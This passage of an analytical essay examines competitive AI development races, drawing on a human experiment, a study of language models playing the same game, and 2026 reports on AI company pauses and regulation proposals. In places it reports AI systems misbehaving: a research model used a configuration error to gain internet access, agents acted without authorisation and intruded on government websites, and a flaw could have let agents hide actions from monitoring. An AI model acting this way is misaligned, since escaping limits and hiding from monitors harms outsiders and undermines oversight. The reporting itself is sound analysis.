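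Only the winner then risked losing everything it had earned. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The three groups fall into the model's three zones. The earnings below are calculated from the rules for players who behave the same way throughout a race of average length. The predictions come from the evolutionary model with strong selection, as reconstructed in *Humans Are More Diverse*, the study of language models. The observed rates exclude the first round.

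| Maximum risk | Zone | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe choices, predicted | Unsafe choices, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Innovation | 59 | 61 | 109 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | Dilemma | 59 | 27 | 49 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | Compliance | 59 | 7 | 12 | 2% | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to make fewer unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. They measured these attitudes by asking participants to pick one of six gambles before the race. The data supported neither hypothesis. Unsafe choices were equally common at 60% and 90%, and people who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose unsafely.

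The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose unsafe development somewhat more often, but the comparison is weak because they played in a later wave and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk, the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

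The rules may explain part of this indifference to risk. Participants could mix safe and unsafe rounds, and a lead of half a step was enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race against a rival that is always safe, a player can win with a single unsafe round and only a 10% risk of ruin, even when the maximum risk is 90%. The player can then expect about 99 units instead of 59. A little unsafe development therefore increases a player's expected winnings in all three groups if the rival doesn't respond. But participants were unsafe in more than half of their rounds, much more than this calculation can justify.

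### Reacting to a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. These analyses were exploratory, so their results are hypotheses to test in a new experiment. The table gives coefficients from two regressions. A positive coefficient means unsafe development was more likely.

| Before the choice | Main regression | Regression planned in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The rival was unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
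| The player was one step further ahead | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| The player was unsafe in the last round | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |
| The player was unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | Not included |

The estimated size of the copying effect depends on the method. A coefficient of 0.607 would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to 65%. In the second regression, which allows each pair of players to have its own general level of unsafe conduct, it would rise only to 57%. That adjustment may remove some real copying, since two players who respond to each other end up alike.

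The evidence on falling behind is weaker, and the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, claims more than the results support. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players were safe in the previous round. If the player was unsafe and the rival was safe, the main regression gives +0.170, so a lead is associated with more unsafe development. A simpler regression that estimates one effect for all situations gives +0.065, which is not statistically significant.

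All the participants also had a rival. Without a group that developed the technology alone, the experiment cannot show that competition made people less safe.

### Does competition spread what pays?

The case for conditional regulation assumes that competition spreads profitable conduct. The experiment didn't test this, because each participant ran only one race and so couldn't watch a whole industry and adopt its most profitable strategy. It does provide some evidence that people respond to a rival's conduct.

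To fit the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to reduce the intensity of selection from 2 to 0.01 and add frequent random changes of strategy. This gives a reason to doubt that payoffs guide people as strongly as the model usually assumes. At an intensity of 0.01, a company has a 62% chance of copying a competitor that earned 50 units more, compared with 50% if payoffs had no influence.

This matters most in the compliance zone, where competition should lead everyone to develop safely without a mandate but had not done so in the 90% group. Two players who each chose unsafe development at random 56% of the time would expect to earn roughly 30 units each, about half what they would earn if both developed safely. A mandate would therefore have helped these players, even though it is unnecessary in this zone according to the model.

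Real companies might respond more to payoffs than people playing a 20-minute game for a few pounds, because they employ staff to estimate risks and have years to learn from mistakes. But they have fewer chances to learn from losing everything, since a company that does can't enter another race.

In the experiment, a setback cost the winner its earnings but harmed neither the rival nor anyone outside the race. The results therefore cannot show whether people would be more careful if their choices endangered the public.

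### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, reports how seven commercial language models played the two-company race. In each race, two copies of the same model competed. Before each choice, the model received the round number, the maximum risk, the state of the race and both companies' previous choices. In the main comparison, the models were given no instructions about what kind of executive to be. The table shows how often five of the models chose unsafe development.

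| Model | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of the five models showed the predicted collapse in unsafe development between 60% and 90% risk. The two GPT models hardly responded to risk. The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, but they still chose unsafe development more than half the time at 90%.

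Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded much more sharply to risk. It was almost always unsafe at 10% risk and almost always safe at 90%. It was unsafe in 33% of the first five rounds across all three risk levels, which suggests that it was usually safe at 60% too. If so, it switched at a lower risk than the evolutionary model predicts, and its choices were close to the best ones for the two players together. Those choices would make sense for a player that expects its rival to reason as it does, as a copy would, but the result doesn't show that Claude reasoned this way.

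The researchers used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, for their direct comparison with the predicted shift. When the text described a technology race, Qwen was safe in every round at all three risk levels. When they presented the same game as a different story, Qwen's unsafe rate was as high as 33% in some versions.

Qwen may not have understood the race. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% about expected earnings. The researchers didn't give this full test to the seven commercial models, so it is unclear how much those models' choices reflect an understanding of the risk.

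For most models, instructions changed the choices far more than the risk did. Researchers told some models that they were running a company and described its executive at one of six levels, from most cautious to boldest. Going from the first level to the last raised the rate of unsafe development by 51 to 98 percentage points. A company that let a language model make such decisions could therefore get almost any level of caution by changing a sentence or two.

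Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5 nano's unsafe rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4 nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. These figures come from only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs changed with the number of players. They neither confirm nor refute the prediction that more competitors make a short race more dangerous.

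A language model can also match people's average choices while behaving differently. GPT-5.4 nano chose the unsafe option in 54% of the first five rounds and people did so in 56%, but people reacted mainly to their rival's last move, while the model showed little sign of doing so. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for people in research on AI races.

### Estimating the model's quantities for AI companies

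Evidence about real developers comes mostly from their own announcements and from news reports. This evidence is enough to roughly estimate some of the model's quantities, but not the most important one, the setback probability.

| Quantity | Estimate for leading developers in 2026 | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed advantage (s) | About 1.1 to 1.5 for particular safety measures | Weak, because it depends on an assumed development time |
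| Setback probability (p_r) | Unknown | Very weak |
| External harm ratio (h) | Above zero, but of unknown size | Good on whether harm occurs, poor on how much |
| Detection probability (p_fo) | Low, if detection means losing customers | Moderate |
| Race length (W) | Probably short in the model's sense | Weak, because nobody has measured the prize |
| Competitive pressure | Present | Moderate, but mostly from people with an interest in the outcome |

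The speed advantage is the easiest to connect with what companies did. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, tightened security and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

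Anthropic delayed the start of the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to protect the model better against theft and to make its behaviour more reliable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that no security incident had prompted the decision. The company also started testing a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of about 60 to 90 days on every leading developer, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

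Suppose a new generation of models takes 26 weeks to develop and each measure delays it by as long as the measure takes. A company that skipped a measure would then have the following speed advantage over one that adopted it.

| Safety measure | Delay | Speed advantage (s) | Dilemma zone in a short race |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | 11 days | 1.06 | 0.06 to 0.69 |
| Anthropic's waiting rule | 14 days | 1.08 | 0.07 to 0.69 |
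| Anthropic's training delay | 6 weeks | 1.23 | 0.19 to 0.73 |
| Proposed legal wait, shortest | 60 days | 1.33 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Proposed legal wait, longest | 90 days | 1.49 | 0.33 to 0.78 |

The true delays are probably shorter, since other work can continue in the meantime, as Anthropic's smaller research projects did. But a company that skipped all its safety work would gain more than one that skipped a single measure. Safety work also requires staff. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

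### Private losses and harm to others

These pauses show that companies sometimes slow down without being legally required to. In a strict winner-takes-all race, a company would gain nothing by slowing down if it expected its rivals to keep going. It is unclear from their conduct alone whether OpenAI and Anthropic feared that another incident would hurt them, cared about harm to others, or believed that a few weeks would not decide the race.

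It is also weak evidence about the setback probability. OpenAI lost 11 days of training after the September incident, far less than the total loss that a setback means in the model. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Neither company has been ruined, but that doesn't usefully limit how high the risk from more capable systems could be, because the race isn't over and those systems may fail in new ways.

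In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how developers build their systems and how societies govern them, rather than being fixed. In the race model, risk also depends on whether a team does the safety work, but the model assumes that a team that does it has no risk. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that safety work removes all risk, and calls even the standard Anthropic aims for woefully inadequate. If safe development still carried a 10% risk, the collective threshold for a speed advantage of 1.23 would rise from 0.19 to 0.27. A mandate would then be worth less, because the required work would prevent fewer disasters.

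There is better evidence that companies' systems can harm outsiders. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The company began a broad review of its agents' activity after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, citing Euronews, reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also intruded on government websites in the United States and Australia.

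The external harm ratio describes these incidents poorly, because outsiders had to deal with an intrusion while the developer kept nearly all its gains. The number of affected organisations doesn't measure the harm either, since some may have suffered serious damage and others none. The incidents support counting harm to outsiders, but they don't show how far the collective threshold should fall.

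### Who finds out, and when

An AI company loses sales through detection, as in the model, only if somebody discovers a problem and customers hear about it and then leave.

Companies make many of these discoveries themselves. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. About three months after the July incident, it publicly reported how many organisations it had contacted, although some of them may have heard sooner.

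Outside experts found other problems, but only after OpenAI gave them access. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, carried out a pilot review earlier in 2026. On 22 October, they reported several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

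These reports show that outsiders can discover unsafe conditions, though often late and with the company's help. They contain no evidence that customers left, so detection as the model defines it may be unlikely even if discovery is fairly common. This matters mainly in a long race, since detection has little effect in a short one.

### How short the race is

In the model's usual example, a race is effectively short if the prize is more than about 27% of what the two teams together earn from the market before the race ends.

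Nobody has measured the prize for the next breakthrough, but investors' valuations suggest its scale. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, according to UA.News. Suppose that a tenth of this, $150 billion, depends on winning. The race would then be short unless the competitors earned more than about $550 billion from existing products before it ended, or about $275 billion a year if it lasted two years. Their sales would have to be higher still, because the race model's interim benefit is what remains after subtracting every cost except safety work, and running AI models is expensive.

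That suggests a short race, but the one-tenth share is only a guess. A valuation includes future profits from ordinary sales, which a company could earn without winning the race. If only 1% of Anthropic's value depended on being first, competitors would need to earn only $55 billion during the race for it to count as long.

The stock market gives some evidence against a winner-takes-all race. Anthropic's shares rose by 16% on 30 November, the day it announced the six-week delay. Investors who thought the delay could make the company lose the whole prize should have sold. However, a stockbroker began recommending the shares that day, and the company joined a major share index, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

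Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to his proposals. He wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This supports one part of the short-race model, in which a small lead is easy to lose. But several companies have stayed in business while taking turns in the lead, which raises doubts about another part of the model.

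The most dangerous prize may be a system that can build its own successor without human help, an ability researchers call full recursive self-improvement. Each system could build the next one faster, so a small lead might grow quickly. Amodei thinks such a system may be possible soon. If he is right, developers could be in a short race even while they earn a lot from existing products.

### Pressure to keep up

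In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make the risks of AI more acute. He called for developers to improve their systems more slowly so that safety work could catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace.

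If the companies faced only an assurance problem, these statements might have helped, because each company would have had more reason to trust the others. But a company gives up nothing by making a statement, and its rivals still can't check what it is doing. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, points out that eleven weeks later there were no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary accord signed at the White House.

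At least one large competitor kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. These releases show that Anthropic couldn't rely on its own restraint to slow the rest of the industry. They don't show that Google skipped any safety work, and it may have trained the models before the September statements.

Some employees also think their companies are moving too fast. Ya Libnan's article cites reporting that many staff at the two companies consider the strongest models in internal use too dangerous to release, and that some would like training of new ones to stop. Employees know more about these systems than most outsiders and could lose money if development slows. But the reporting gives no number of employees, and fear of a system does not show that competition made the company build it too quickly.

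### Why companies ask for common rules

On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. He proposed compulsory risk assessments and independent tests, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, authorities could block the training or release of a model whose risks were unacceptable. He also proposed the 60- to 90-day wait and safety standards that get stricter as a model's abilities increase.

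OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal the same day. They want to limit how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become, with higher limits for companies that have proved that their safeguards work. They suggest measuring intelligence by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison difficult. The proposal leaves open what the government would do and what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

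A developer in a real dilemma would also ask for common rules out of self-interest, so the harder question is whether it would gain from avoiding disasters, or from spending less on the race or keeping out competitors.

Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that a slower pace would suit the leading companies because each new generation of models costs much more than the last. UA.News summarises his argument as one about profits, since investors can see a clearer path to them if companies stop spending ever larger sums. The race model can include this cost. If cutting corners makes a company 1.23 times as fast but racing at that speed costs it an extra k per round, in units of what a safe company earns, both companies do better by slowing down if

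1 > 1.23(1 − p_r) − k.

With no risk of disaster, this holds whenever k is above 0.23. Companies could therefore sincerely want a common slowdown even if their systems were perfectly safe, so asking for one does not prove that the risk is high.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, objects that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. A large company could absorb the fixed cost of compliance, but many businesses that adapt small models could not. Amodei replies that the law would apply only at or near the frontier. He would let a regulator decide where that is, so smaller companies cannot yet know whether they would be exempt. Exempting them could also leave small models that anyone can download and alter unregulated, and these models worry safety advocates.

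A rule that drives out competitors could protect large companies and also make a short race safer in the model, because the dilemma zone narrows when there are fewer teams. But customers would have fewer suppliers and might pay more.

The antitrust objection centres on harm to customers. A lawsuit claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming people who pay for their services (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The article reports no ruling on the claim. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". An agreement that prevents disasters can look much like a cartel, since both restrict competition and raise their members' earnings. A slowdown required by law would reduce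 the antitrust problem, but the delay could still harm customers.

Other critics distrust the likely inspectors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a strongly partisan article, alleges that many of the organisations likely to supply outside evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Even if the allegation is exaggerated, letting a company influence who inspects it is a real weakness in any inspection system. Licensing by a public authority would help only if the authority checked for such ties.

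The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, while AI regulation is now debated openly and the public is wary of the industry. Business tends to lose influence as an issue becomes politically important. However, some of the lobbying was also happening out of public view. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress came to light in October, and that one of its main lobbyists then promised changes on whether federal rules would override state laws.

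Amodei proposes that states remain free to set stricter rules in many areas, and that companies remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have followed the law. A company seeking only protection would normally ask for a single federal standard and immunity for anyone who met it. But he published these proposals after the draft bill drew criticism, so they may partly reflect political pressure.

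Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait by itself but wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for every company. A company in a dilemma would accept a longer delay if its rivals had to accept it too. But a company that wanted to preserve its position could make the same request, since a common delay would also hold back competitors trying to catch up. Anthropic has at least accepted the 14-day delay without any promise that others will follow.

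Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees that the AI industry needs to slow down. Nvidia sells the equipment for training AI models and would probably receive fewer orders if the industry did slow down. There are therefore financial interests on both sides of the debate over common rules, and neither side's statements can establish how dangerous the race is.

Actions that companies take at their own expense are better evidence. Anthropic has said that it will delay training again if its safety and security work is not good enough by January 2027. If it did so while rivals kept releasing models, the delay would be hard to explain as an attempt to hold competitors back.
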